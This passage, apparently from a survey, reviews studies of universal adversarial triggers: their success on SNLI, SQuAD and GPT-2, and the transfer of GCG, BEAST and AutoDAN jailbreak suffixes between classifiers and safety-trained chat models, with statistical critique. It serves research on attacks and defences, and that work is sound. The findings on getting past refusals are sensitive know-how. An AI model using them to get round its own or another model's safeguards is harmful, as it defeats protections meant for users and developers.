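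On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a trigger's success on unseen inputs depended almost entirely on the pair's correct label. The table shows results for ESIM and DA, the two models whose gradients Wallace and colleagues averaged to find single-word triggers. Each drop in accuracy is an average over the five best words for that label.

| Correct label | ESIM without a trigger | Average drop, ESIM | Average drop, DA |
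|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% | 88.7 points | 89.0 points |
| Neutral | 84.6% | 80.9 points | 63.7 points |
| Contradiction | 86.3% | 8.0 points | 18.2 points |

ESIM classified only 0.03% of the entailment pairs correctly when "nobody" was added in front. It still classified 73.3% of the contradiction pairs correctly with "joyously", the strongest word against them.

A trigger may perform poorly on held-out inputs because it fits only the examples it was built from, or because the search found nothing effective. Comparing accuracy on the pairs used to build the trigger with accuracy on the test pairs would distinguish these explanations, but the published table covers only the test pairs. The second explanation is more likely here because a single word has little capacity to fit the details of thousands of pairs.

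### Question answering, with an interval

Because SQuAD's test set is private, Wallace and colleagues built the triggers using 2,000 examples set aside from the training data, and tested the triggers on the development set. They counted an attack as successful only if the model returned exactly the planted answer. The results below are for triggers built on a single copy of BiDAF, the source model.

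| Question type | Questions | Planted answer alone | Full trigger | Approximate 95% interval for the full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 24% to 39% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 45% to 51% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 40% to 48% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 42% to 51% |

The intervals do not appear in the paper but follow from its counts. For "why" questions, 31.6% of 155 is 49 successes. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of questions, the usual approximation is

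$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.316 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.316 \times 0.684}{155}} = 0.316 \pm 0.073$$

This gives an interval of roughly 24% to 39%. The planted answer alone succeeded on one of the 155 questions, so the surrounding tokens clearly matter. But the interval is too wide to distinguish a "why" trigger with a true rate of 31% from one with a true rate of 37%.

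The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. SQuAD usually asks several questions about the same paragraph, and a trigger that fails on one of them may fail on the others, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. To measure how much the rate would vary if they ran the search again, the researchers would need more triggers.

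The planted answer alone is a useful control, but shuffled triggers are a better match for the full trigger because they contain all the same words. For the triggers built on two copies of BiDAF, shuffling lowered the success rate for "who" questions only from 34.4% to an average of 27.8%, so most of the effect did not depend on word order. For "when" questions, the shuffled triggers averaged 21.2%, compared with 28.6% for the date alone, so the wrong surrounding text can evidently make the model less likely to choose a planted answer.

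These rates cover every question of a given type, including those that BiDAF gets wrong anyway. Without a trigger, it gives the exact right answer to 80.6% of "when" questions but only 32.3% of "why" questions. So a success rate of 31.6% does not mean that the trigger made 31.6% of correct answers wrong.

### The GPT-2 test

The evidence of universality is much weaker for text generation. Wallace and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model their six-token trigger, collected 100 continuations and labelled them by hand. They report that 63% contained an explicitly racist statement and that 98% were racial, offensive or both.

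The detailed figures contain an error. Each continuation received one of four labels, but the published shares add up to 110%: 63% racist, 20% racial but not offensive, 25% offensive but not racist, and 2% none of these. The 2% fits the 98% in the main text, so the mistake is probably in one or more of the other three shares. The shares for a larger GPT-2, on which the researchers tried the same trigger, do add up to 100%.

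Even with correct counts, the test would provide little evidence of universality, because all 100 continuations came from the same input, the trigger alone. They differ only because the model picks each token partly at random from the ten most likely. The test shows that the trigger by itself usually leads to racist or offensive text, but it does not measure how often this happens when a user's own words follow, which is the situation defined in the objective. For that situation, the paper includes only a few sample outputs and an invitation to try others in an online demonstration.

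As their one control, the researchers tested a single word from the trigger. It produced explicitly racist text in only 2 of 100 samples, so that word does not explain the result. They did not report results for a random or neutral six-token prompt. A direct test would put the trigger before a hundred different user texts and compare the outputs with those from the same texts alone and from the same texts after a neutral sequence. The researchers call the labels highly subjective, so it would also help if the labelers did not know which outputs followed a trigger.

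### Length and position

Later tests on classifiers confirm that longer triggers work better on unseen text. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) built triggers for DistilBERT, a compact language model they used to classify reviews. On the test set, five tokens cut accuracy from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 10% on negative ones. Ten tokens cut it to 0.4% and 1.6%. They don't describe a random-token control or a ban on sentiment words, so some of the drop may come from sentiment words in the triggers.

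Xu and colleagues varied the triggers' length and position together. The triggers were meant to make a classifier, a version of the language model BERT specialised in legal text, label unfair clauses as fair. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on unfair clauses from the 20 test contracts when a trigger was added. Its accuracy without a trigger was 80.1%.

| Trigger length | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
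|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 56.7% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 5 tokens | 31.4% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 8 tokens | 12.8% | 16.9% | 19.2% |

The effect of length is far larger than the sampling error. The test contracts contain about 400 unfair clauses, so the figures in the top row are uncertain by about five points either way, and the differences between positions in that row could be due to chance. But the start was the best position at all three lengths, both with and without word fragments and special markers allowed in the search. Excluding them weakened each of the nine triggers by 0.9 to 5.7 points.

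The baseline is slightly uncertain because the paper gives 80.1% as both the accuracy on unfair clauses and the F1 score, which also depends on how many fair clauses the classifier flags by mistake.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues inserted, without any search, eight words typical of fair clauses in the training data. Accuracy fell to about 76% or about 60%, depending on the statistic used to choose the words. Both drops were far smaller than the drop caused by an optimised trigger of the same length. Arbitrary words may do even less damage, because these were chosen for their association with fair clauses.

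Each figure in the table belongs to a separate trigger, built for that position. The experiment therefore shows where an attacker can build the strongest trigger, but not whether a trigger still works when moved. Wallace and colleagues tested this by taking question-answering triggers built for the start of a paragraph and placing them at the end. The success rate for "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 37.4%, a difference within the sampling error calculated above. The rate fell from 42.9% to 31.6% for "where", from 39.4% to 13.9% for "when" and from 34.4% to 13.5% for "who". A trigger that works on many different paragraphs can therefore still depend heavily on its position in them.

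### What random tokens can do

An experiment on stated confidence shows how misleading a result can be without a random control. Language models can output a percentage with each answer as a measure of confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for a fixed sequence that lowers this percentage on many questions when added to the system prompt. Their evolutionary search started from words related to uncertainty and required only the model's replies.

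The table compares the resulting triggers with random tokens on Llama 3 8B. Its figures are averages over three sets of questions and four ways of asking the model for its answer and confidence.

| Effect | Random tokens | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in stated confidence | 0.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Questions on which confidence fell | 57.7% | 66.2% |
| Correct answers that changed | 45.2% | 55.9% |
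| Wrong answers that changed | 62.0% | 62.4% |

The average confidence fell substantially only with the optimised triggers, so the search achieved its goal. The fall ranged from 0.2 to 29.5 points across the twelve combinations. In the other rows, random tokens (middle column) changed almost as many answers as the triggers did (last column), which suggests that Llama's answers were unstable under any added text. More than half of the correct answers changed with the trigger, but this is only about 11 points more than with random tokens, so the last column alone overstates the trigger's effect.

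### A model that returns decisions

The most thorough recent test of universality is Liu and colleagues' October 2026 study of Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For each of nine public datasets, they built a suffix using ten documents and tested it on 30 others (24 for one dataset). They used only documents for which the correct answer was "yes" and Jev gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.8, so every success turned a correct, confident answer into a wrong one.

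Jev returns slightly different probabilities when it receives the same request twice, so its answer for a document close to the threshold could change by chance. To avoid this, the researchers queried each test document ten times and counted a change only if most of the answers were wrong. The suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers (43%), and 122 when the researchers repeated the test with fresh queries.

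The controls leave little doubt that the particular suffixes caused the changes. Jev answered all 264 documents correctly without a suffix, and again with a short neutral note. The note had fewer tokens than most of the suffixes, but shuffling each suffix, which keeps its words and roughly its length, also changed no answers. The text the searches started from changed none either.

Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 37% to 49% for the overall success rate. This interval assumes the 264 documents are independent, although they share only nine suffixes, whose success rates ranged from 10% to 67%. For the two weakest suffixes, the search used up its budget without raising the average probability of "no" above one half, even on the documents used to build them. If the nine datasets are the units instead, the interval for the average rate widens to about 27% to 60%. The wider interval is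 the better guide to what a new search on a new dataset would achieve.

The study also compares universal suffixes with suffixes tailored to single documents. A separate search for each document succeeded on 58 of 180 (32%), a lower rate than the universal suffixes achieved on documents not used to build them. This doesn't show that tailoring is worse, because each tailored search could test only 2,000 candidates, while a universal search could test 5,000, each on ten documents. The number of successful tailored searches was also still rising when they reached their limit.

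Jev takes its question as part of the input, so the researchers could also test each suffix on the other eight tasks, with different documents and a different question. One suffix was built on full scientific papers, with a question about whether the paper is about computer science. It changed 90% to 100% of the answers in five other tasks, including deciding whether a news text was about sports and whether a patent was about chemistry or metallurgy. On unseen papers from its own dataset, the same suffix changed only half of the answers.

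This was the best of nine suffixes, and each test used 20 documents with three queries per document. With 18 successes out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the effect is large even at the low end. The average rate over all 72 combinations of a suffix and another task was much lower, at 18%, and only 11 combinations reached 50%.

### Seen and unseen requests to chat models

For chat models, the inputs are requests that the model should refuse, and the question is whether a suffix built on some requests works on others. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the 2025 journal version of their study, built triggers on 25 requests from AdvBench, a collection that pairs each harmful request with an agreeing first sentence. They tested the triggers on 25 further AdvBench requests and on four other benchmarks:

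| Benchmark | Requests | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | Ten kinds of malicious intent, such as theft and tax fraud |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Disputed topics, such as vaccination and immigration |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Requests for hate speech |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Unsafe questions from a dataset used in safety training |

The original AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, including 25 requests with the word "bomb". If similar requests are used both to build a trigger and to test it, the test requests are hardly new. The researchers therefore used a smaller selection that others had put together for variety.

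The researchers report the added success rate, which is the attack success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it. If a model answers 10% of requests harmfully without a trigger and 45% with one, the added success rate is 35 points. Subtracting the rate without the trigger matters because some chat models give many harmful answers without any attack. They set negative values to zero, which introduces a small upward bias. A useless trigger may raise the success rate slightly in one test and lower it in another, and counting the decreases as zero makes the average positive.

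In the main result, triggers that worked on the 25 requests they were built from also worked on new requests. This was tested on four models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). In all four, the triggers raised the success rate even more on unseen AdvBench requests than on the original 25. The increase was almost as large on three of the other benchmarks and clearly smaller, though still substantial, on Q-Harm.

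The higher rate on unseen requests probably means only that those 25 were easier. Each request changes the rate by four percentage points, and a rate near 50% on so few requests is uncertain by about 20 points either way. The results on the larger benchmarks are better evidence, especially those for hate speech, which differs considerably from the requests used to build the triggers. Meade and colleagues point out that all the requests are similar in length and many are similar in style. A suffix that works after one short sentence may be less effective after a page of text.

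A trigger has to work on the requests it was built from before it can work on new ones, and triggers often failed this first test on models trained by preference optimisation, which uses judgements of which answers are better. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, two of three triggers produced no harmful answers even to the requests they were built from. The three triggers raised the success rate by an average of 4 percentage points, so the third must have raised it by about 12 points, or 3 requests out of 25. Reporting only the best trigger would have given a figure three times the average.

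Meade and colleagues also tried to reproduce results for BEAST, a 2024 search that builds suffixes from tokens the model considers likely. Its developers had reported that, on the chat model Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded on 95.0% of the requests used to build the suffixes and 84.4% of new ones. Three new runs averaged 33.3% and 35.8%, with a spread of about 25 points either way. In both studies the triggers worked nearly as well on new requests as on old ones, and the results differed far more between the studies than between the two sets of requests. For this attack, relying on a single run would cause more error than testing on the requests used to build the suffixes.

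### Two ways to count a harmful answer

The BEAST figures use the measure from Zou and colleagues (2023), which searches each reply for a list of phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". If none of them appears, the attack counts as a success. The check is fast and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer mentions that the act is illegal, and it counts an evasive or nonsensical answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases. In one example from Meade and colleagues, a model asked for help with shoplifting replied with a cheerful guide to avoiding theft. The published part of that reply contains nothing on the list.

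For their main results, Meade and colleagues used the trained judge Llama-Guard instead. To check it, they labelled 256 replies by hand and found that its labels agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good agreement, but the labels could still differ on a fair number of replies. All 256 replies came from triggers built on the two Vicuna models, so the result may not hold as well for other models.

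The trained judge, Llama-Guard, assesses whether a reply is harmful. The researchers did not measure whether replies were relevant or useful, which would matter to an attacker. An insulting reply to a request for hacking instructions would count as harmful even if it contained no instructions. The researchers also cut every reply off after 64 tokens, so the judged text showed how an answer began but often not whether the model went on to give the details.

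## Transfer between classifiers, question-answering models and GPT-2

A trigger that works on new inputs may still fail on a new model. A trigger transfers when it is optimised on one model, the source model, and also causes the target output on another, the receiving model, which was not used in the search. In the strict sense, the attacker also gets no feedback from the receiving model. An attacker who tries fifty triggers on it and keeps the best is running a black-box search, and the result will look better than it would from transfer alone.

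The smallest difference between two models is the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of training examples. Models can also differ in architecture, embeddings, tokenizer, size or training data. Most published comparisons use models that differ in several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference affects transfer.

### One difference at a time

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of the seed in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with one-billion-parameter language models that other researchers had trained three times on each of 25 collections of text. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They sent every model about 3,200 ready-made prompts designed to get around refusals, and compared how often each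 prompt worked on each pair of models.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation of success rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| Whole pretraining run, same text | 0.811 |
| Whole pretraining run, different text | 0.779 |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from doing a new run, and also changing the text adds little. Repeating a run with its original seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable.

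This is less of an obstacle for an attacker than it sounds, because a strong attack on one model usually stayed strong on another trained on the same text. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs, but the prompts that worked most often on one worked 93% as often on the other. Chang and colleagues did not optimise any prompts on these models. A trigger search exploits the details of one network, so triggers may lose more of their effectiveness than this between training runs.

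Fine-tuning a model seems to have a similar effect. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares attacks on a released model called Laya with attacks on a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning lowered the average success rate over five kinds of injected text from 55.8% to 31.2%. The attacks that worked best on the original still tended to work best on the fine-tuned version, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across 45 attack conditions.

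Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied larger differences between models in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 classifiers of news stories or film reviews and attacked them by replacing words with synonyms, chosen separately for each text. They compared transfer between different models with transfer between two copies that differed only in their starting weights. With one attack method on news stories, transfer was 29 percentage points lower when the models split text differently (into words, word pieces or characters), 20 lower when the architecture changed, 9 lower when the embeddings changed and 7 lower when the number of layers changed. A second attack method gave gaps of at most 5 points, but the four changes ranked in the same order for both methods and both datasets.

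Transfer was also asymmetric. Examples built on BERT and its relatives, which are pretrained on large amounts of text, fooled LSTMs, an older type of network, 35.7% of the time. Examples built on LSTMs fooled the BERT family only 19.0% of the time. These attacks were not universal, so the percentages do not apply to triggers, though the order of the factors may.

### Sentence pairs and film reviews

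Wallace and colleagues used two models, ESIM and DA, to find single-word triggers for SNLI sentence pairs, then tested the words on a third model, DA-ELMo, that they had left out of the search. Any one of the five best words for the entailment label cut DA-ELMo's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to between 0.15% and 1.01%.

The transfer is nearly perfect, but the models are closely related. All three learned from the same sentence pairs, so they may have picked up the same associations between words and labels. DA-ELMo also differs from DA only in its embeddings. Some of the words, such as "nobody", arguably change the correct label too, in which case agreement between models is not a shared mistake.

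The held-out model's accuracy fell by an average of 90.3 points on entailment pairs and 19.4 points on contradiction pairs, the largest drops of the three models. Wallace and colleagues write that it fell the most without excepting neutral pairs, on which it fell by 64.1 points and ESIM fell by 80.9.

Transfer is less even when the search uses only one model. Singla and colleagues took words found on ESIM and tried them on DA:

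| Trigger | Correct label | ESIM accuracy | DA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | Entailment | 0.06% | 0.18% |
| "cats" | Entailment | 0.69% | 0.7% |
| "whatsoever" | Entailment | 0.6% | 43% |
| "spacecraft" | Neutral | 12% | 8.4% |
| "orangutan" | Neutral | 12% | 75% |

"Orangutan" hardly affected DA, whose accuracy on neutral pairs is about 80% without a trigger. An attacker could not have predicted this from the ESIM results, since "orangutan" and "spacecraft" worked equally well on ESIM. A search that averages over both models would probably have rejected "orangutan".

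The same researchers also tested triggers from one film-review classifier on another with different embeddings. The triggers cut the first model's accuracy to less than 10%. On the second model, which uses ELMo, they cut accuracy from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones. But the trigger for positive reviews was "useless endurance useless", and the one for negative reviews began with "compassionately". Any competent classifier should respond to "useless", so this experiment shows little about whether flaws transfer.

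### Question answering

The question-answering experiments involve more varied models. The source model, BiDAF, represents whole words with GloVe embeddings. Wallace and colleagues tested the triggers generated using BiDAF on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two other versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that builds word representations from characters. All the models were trained on SQuAD.

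The researchers also trained a second copy of BiDAF with a different seed and built triggers on both copies together, so that the triggers would not depend on the peculiarities of one training run. The table gives the share of questions for which each receiving model returned exactly the planted answer.

| Question type | Receiving model | Planted answer alone | Trigger from one source model | Trigger from two source models |
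|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | QANet | 3.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| | ELMo | 12.9% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| | Character | 0.0% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Who | QANet | 14.5% | 21.9% | 28.9% |
| | ELMo | 1.0% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| | Character | 10.4% | 15.4% | 33.5% |
| When | QANet | 19.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| | ELMo | 26.5% | 31.4% | 24.8% |
| | Character | 7.7% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Where | QANet | 5.4% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
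| | ELMo | 0.6% | 5.9% | 30.7% |
| | Character | 0.2% | 9.4% | 8.4% |

With one source model, every trigger did better than the planted answer alone, though sometimes only slightly. For "when" questions on QANet, the optimised tokens added 1.6 points to the score of the date alone. Results for the same pair of models varied widely by question type. The ELMo model returned the planted answer to half of the "why" questions, more often than the source model did, but to only 4% of the "who" questions. Without a trigger, it was also the most accurate model, so accuracy alone gave no protection.

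The second source model raised success most for "who" questions on the character model, from 15.4% to 33.5%, and for "where" questions on the ELMo model, from 5.9% to 30.7%. QANet showed smaller gains on all three question types for which the trigger changed. For "why" questions, the search returned the same trigger with one source model or two. The two-model trigger did worse than the one-model trigger on the ELMo model for "when" questions, where it also did worse than the date alone, and slightly worse on the character model for "where" questions. Each figure comes from a single trigger, and another run of either search might have found a different one, so the smaller gains and losses may be due to chance.

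The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, with 72% of "why" questions answered with the planted phrase. This is not transfer in the strict sense, because Wallace and colleagues removed tokens from the finished trigger and queried the receiving ELMo model to find which shortened version worked best. The best version reached 72.9%, compared with 49.7% for the original trigger. An attacker would need at least black-box access to the receiving model to do the same.

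Removing tokens also raised success on the ELMo model for the other question types. The rate rose from 30.7% with the best unshortened trigger to 51.3% for "where", from 31.4% to 42.8% for "when" and from 7.3% to 9.5% for "who". On BiDAF, the source model, removing any token lowered the success rate. Some tokens therefore helped on BiDAF but lowered success on the ELMo model, which is a form of overfitting to a model rather than to a set of inputs.

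### From GPT-2 to a larger GPT-2 and OPT

The evidence for transfer in text generation comes from one trigger. Wallace and colleagues optimised it on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and tried it on the 345-million-parameter version. They labelled 58% of 100 outputs from the larger model as explicitly racist, compared with 63% for the smaller one. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the trigger may have been equally effective on both models.

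The two models belong to the same family, share a tokenizer and training text, and differ mainly in size. The larger model's outputs were also more fluent, so an attacker who built the trigger with less compute on the smaller model would have benefited from using it on the larger one. In both tests, though, no user text followed the trigger.

Subhash and colleagues later reused this trigger on OPT-350M, a model of similar size from Meta, and report that it also produced racist and offensive text. They give no success rate and no comparison with a neutral prompt. They also say that triggers transfer across several models that use the same tokenization algorithm, but they don't count successes or failures. A single reused trigger cannot establish that triggers fail whenever the tokenizer changes, though such failures would be consistent with the results of Yuan and colleagues on synonym attacks.

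### Between pretrained models

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives stronger evidence that triggers can transfer between separately pretrained models. The researchers used models that learn by filling in hidden words. After training on a few labelled examples, such a model can classify a film review by filling the gap in "It was a … movie". The researchers searched for triggers that stop RoBERTa-large from guessing hidden words in ordinary text, without using any classification data. They then added these triggers to the inputs of classifiers for six tasks, including fake news, hate speech and film reviews.

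On classifiers built from RoBERTa-large, the best set of five-token triggers changed 49.9% of correct predictions on average, compared with about 18% for random words. The same triggers changed about 41% on classifiers built from BERT-large, which has a different tokenizer and less training text. An attack counted as successful if any one of three triggers worked, which raises all these figures, including the one for random words. The published BERT results include no random words for comparison. *LinkPrompt* (2024), a follow-up that looks for more natural triggers, reports transfer from RoBERTa-large to BERT-large, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, but describes the GPT-3.5-turbo test as preliminary.

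Xu, Chen and colleagues also found that classifiers made by conventional fine-tuning, which replaces the fill-in-the-blank task with a new output layer, were not vulnerable to these triggers. Sharing a pretrained model is therefore not enough for transfer if the later training changes how the model is used.

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) studied helpful prompts, but covered more pairs of models than any of the attack papers. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, they used the AutoPrompt search to find five-token prompts that draw facts such as birthplaces out of a model, and tested them on 15 models. Prompts built on BERT-base retrieved 50.1% of the facts from that model, 47.0% from BERT-large, 32.3% from RoBERTa-base and 4.7% from the smallest GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure is low partly because that model does poorly on the task, since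 even prompts built on it retrieved only 11.4%. In general, prompts transferred best between sizes of the same model, and those built on larger models lost more accuracy when transferred.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tried a two-model search, in which one model shortlists tokens and the other tests them. When BERT-base shortlisted and T5-large tested, the prompts' average accuracy over the 15 models was 29.5%, compared with 26.9% for prompts from BERT-base alone and 18.9% for those from T5-large alone. When T5-large shortlisted and GPT-2 medium tested, it was 16.0%, lower than with either model alone. Adding a model to the search can help, as it did with the two copies of BiDAF, but a badly chosen pair made the prompts less general here.

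### Layerwise triggers

If triggers overfit to the source model's output, one remedy is to target a hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the calculation, instead. In *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023) look for triggers that disturb such a layer, expecting a large disturbance to spread through the later layers and change the prediction.

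Let $l(x)$ be the numbers that layer $l$ produces for an input $x$, written as embeddings. If a replacement in the trigger changes the input from $x$ to $x'$, then approximately

$$l(x') - l(x) \approx J_l(x)\,(x' - x)$$

This is HotFlip's first-order estimate, applied to a whole layer instead of a single loss. The matrix $J_l$ contains the derivative of every number in the layer with respect to every number in the input. The search looks for the largest change in the layer, measured by raising the absolute value of each entry to a power $q$ and adding up the results. A high $q$ gives most of the weight to the entries that change most.

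Scoring tokens this way would take a separate pass through the network for each one, so the researchers use a second linear approximation that scores the whole vocabulary at once. They shortlist ten tokens per position and test them by the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. The search does not require the correct labels for the inputs.

Tsymboi and colleagues compared the layerwise method with a version of the 2019 search that also works without labels, using three similar models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. On the source model, triggers of up to three tokens had nearly the same average fooling rate with both methods, 38.9% for the layerwise method and 38.4% for the 2019 one. The table gives average fooling rates after transfer, calculated from the published results for three-token triggers. The tasks were to recognise paraphrases (MRPC), to decide whether a sentence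 answers a question (QNLI) and to classify film reviews (SST-2).

| Kind of transfer | Averaged within | 2019 method | Layerwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another model, same task | MRPC | 32.5% | 50.7% |
| | QNLI | 29.9% | 37.1% |
| | SST-2 | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| To another task, same kind of model | ALBERT | 12.9% | 26.5% |
| | BERT | 20.5% | 25.5% |
| | RoBERTa | 15.7% | 18.5% |

Overall, the layerwise method gained 9.3 points between models and 7.1 points between tasks. It did better in 14 of the 18 comparisons between models, but much of the average gain came from paraphrases. Both methods lost far more effectiveness when the task changed than when the model changed, although the 2019 triggers still changed 16% of predictions on average.

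The comparison, however, gives the layerwise method an advantage. Its search produced one trigger for each of the twelve layers, and the researchers tested all twelve on the receiving model before choosing which to report. For the 2019 method, they took the trigger that worked best on the source model. In the task-to-task tests, they chose the layerwise trigger using texts from a similar public dataset, which still requires querying the receiving model. Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge that this extra tuning plays a crucial role and that a fairer procedure is possible. A better baseline would have been the best of twelve triggers from separate runs of the 2019 search, chosen in the same way.

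The fooling rate can also count correct behaviour as a successful attack. One layerwise trigger, "unsuitable improper whether", changed 37.5% of BERT's predictions and 34.7% of RoBERTa's on film reviews. Its first two words express criticism, so a classifier that switched to a negative prediction may have been correct. "WHY voted beyond" is more convincing evidence of transfer because it expresses no opinion. It changed about 40% of predictions both for ALBERT on QNLI and for RoBERTa on MRPC.

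Triggers transfer between tasks more easily when a single model performs all of them, as the commercial model Jev does. The suffix that Liu and colleagues built on scientific papers also changed 45% of answers about documents from the European Court of Human Rights. A suffix they built on one collection of AI agents' action records lowered Jev's scores on the same task in a second collection as much as the suffix built for that collection. Applications that share a model like Jev may also share its weaknesses, whereas an attacker who wants to disrupt several conventional classifiers has to attack each one.

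## Transfer between safety-trained chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, each with their own data and methods, so a trigger that gets past one model's refusals may have no effect on another. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that triggers built on small open models often work on others, including commercial models whose weights are secret. Tests on a wider range of models have since found much less transfer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different models and combined repeated runs in different ways.

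### The 2023 claim

Zou and colleagues used GCG to build two suffixes on both sizes of Vicuna and a third on the Vicuna and Guanaco models together, optimising each suffix on 25 harmful requests. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent these to models not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request.

The table gives their success rates on five commercial models.

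| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

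The bottom row counts an attack as successful if any of four suffixes derived from the three runs gets an answer, which produces much higher figures than a single fixed trigger does. On PaLM 2, no single suffix worked on more than 36.1% of requests, but 66.0% of requests were answered with at least one of the four. The paper's introduction quotes the 66%, where readers may mistake it for the success rate of one universal trigger. The researchers also drew eight replies from PaLM 2 to each request and counted a success if any of them complied, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. For the GPT models, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

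Even the single-suffix rates were high for 2023. The better Vicuna suffix raised GPT-4's rate by 26.5 percentage points over the request alone, although nobody outside OpenAI had access to GPT-4's weights. Claude 2 was the exception at 2.1% (eight of 388 requests), though a content filter in the chat interface may have stopped some of the others before they reached the model.

On several open models that were not used in the search, the best of the three suffixes succeeded on close to 100% of requests. The result for Pythia 12B is not good evidence of transfer, because the model also answered nearly every request when the researchers simply told it to begin by agreeing. The optimised tokens may have contributed nothing in that case.

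The paper lists Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained extensively for safety, among the receiving models but gives no transfer rate for it. A GCG suffix built directly on this model worked on 84 of 100 new requests.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested the claim on 13 open chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Six were trained for safety with preference optimisation, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families. The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, along with Koala, MPT and OpenChat.

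The researchers used three groups of source models that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023: the smaller Vicuna alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They built three suffixes on each group and tested all nine on all 13 models. The test used the same 25 requests as the search, so unfamiliar requests could not explain a suffix's failure on a new model. Llama-Guard judged the replies. The results are added success rates, averaged over the three suffixes from each group.

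For all six preference-optimised models, the average was close to zero whichever group supplied the suffixes. Among the other models, suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT, and those built only on Vicuna worked to some extent on the smaller Guanaco and on Koala. OpenChat resisted them even though it had no preference optimisation for safety.

The triggers may have failed on the six resistant models because the source models were too different from them. To test this, the researchers also built triggers on the preference-optimised models, using each model alone and then each pair from the same family. None of these nine combinations produced triggers that worked consistently on other models. Triggers built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not work reliably on the 13-billion version, or the other way round, although the two models share a tokenizer. By contrast,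 the one published trigger for GPT-2 had worked about equally well on two sizes of that model.

Triggers failed to transfer within the Llama 2 family partly because the search found only weak ones. Those built on the larger Llama 2 added only 4 points on that model itself, so they had little effect to transfer. The Vicuna suffixes are better evidence of poor transfer, because GCG quickly finds triggers that work on Vicuna, and these still failed on all six preference-optimised models.

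Meade and colleagues tested only GCG in their 2024 preprint and acknowledged this as a limitation. For the journal version, they added BEAST and AutoDAN, neither of which uses gradients to choose tokens. AutoDAN instead rewrites readable prompts through repeated random changes. Triggers found on Vicuna with either method transferred inconsistently, and again worst to the preference-optimised models.

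The AutoDAN results also show how much success rates can change when someone repeats the work. The table compares the published rates for prompts built on the smaller Vicuna with the average of three new runs. Both count any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | Published rate | Average of three new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (source) | 97.7% | 46.7% |
| Guanaco 7B | 70.6% | 97.3% |
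| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.4% | 0.0% |

In the new runs, the success rate on Guanaco was twice that on the source model. These rates don't subtract the success rate without a trigger, so part of Guanaco's rate may come from requests it would have answered anyway. The published rate on Llama 2 was already low.

### Repeating the 2023 experiment

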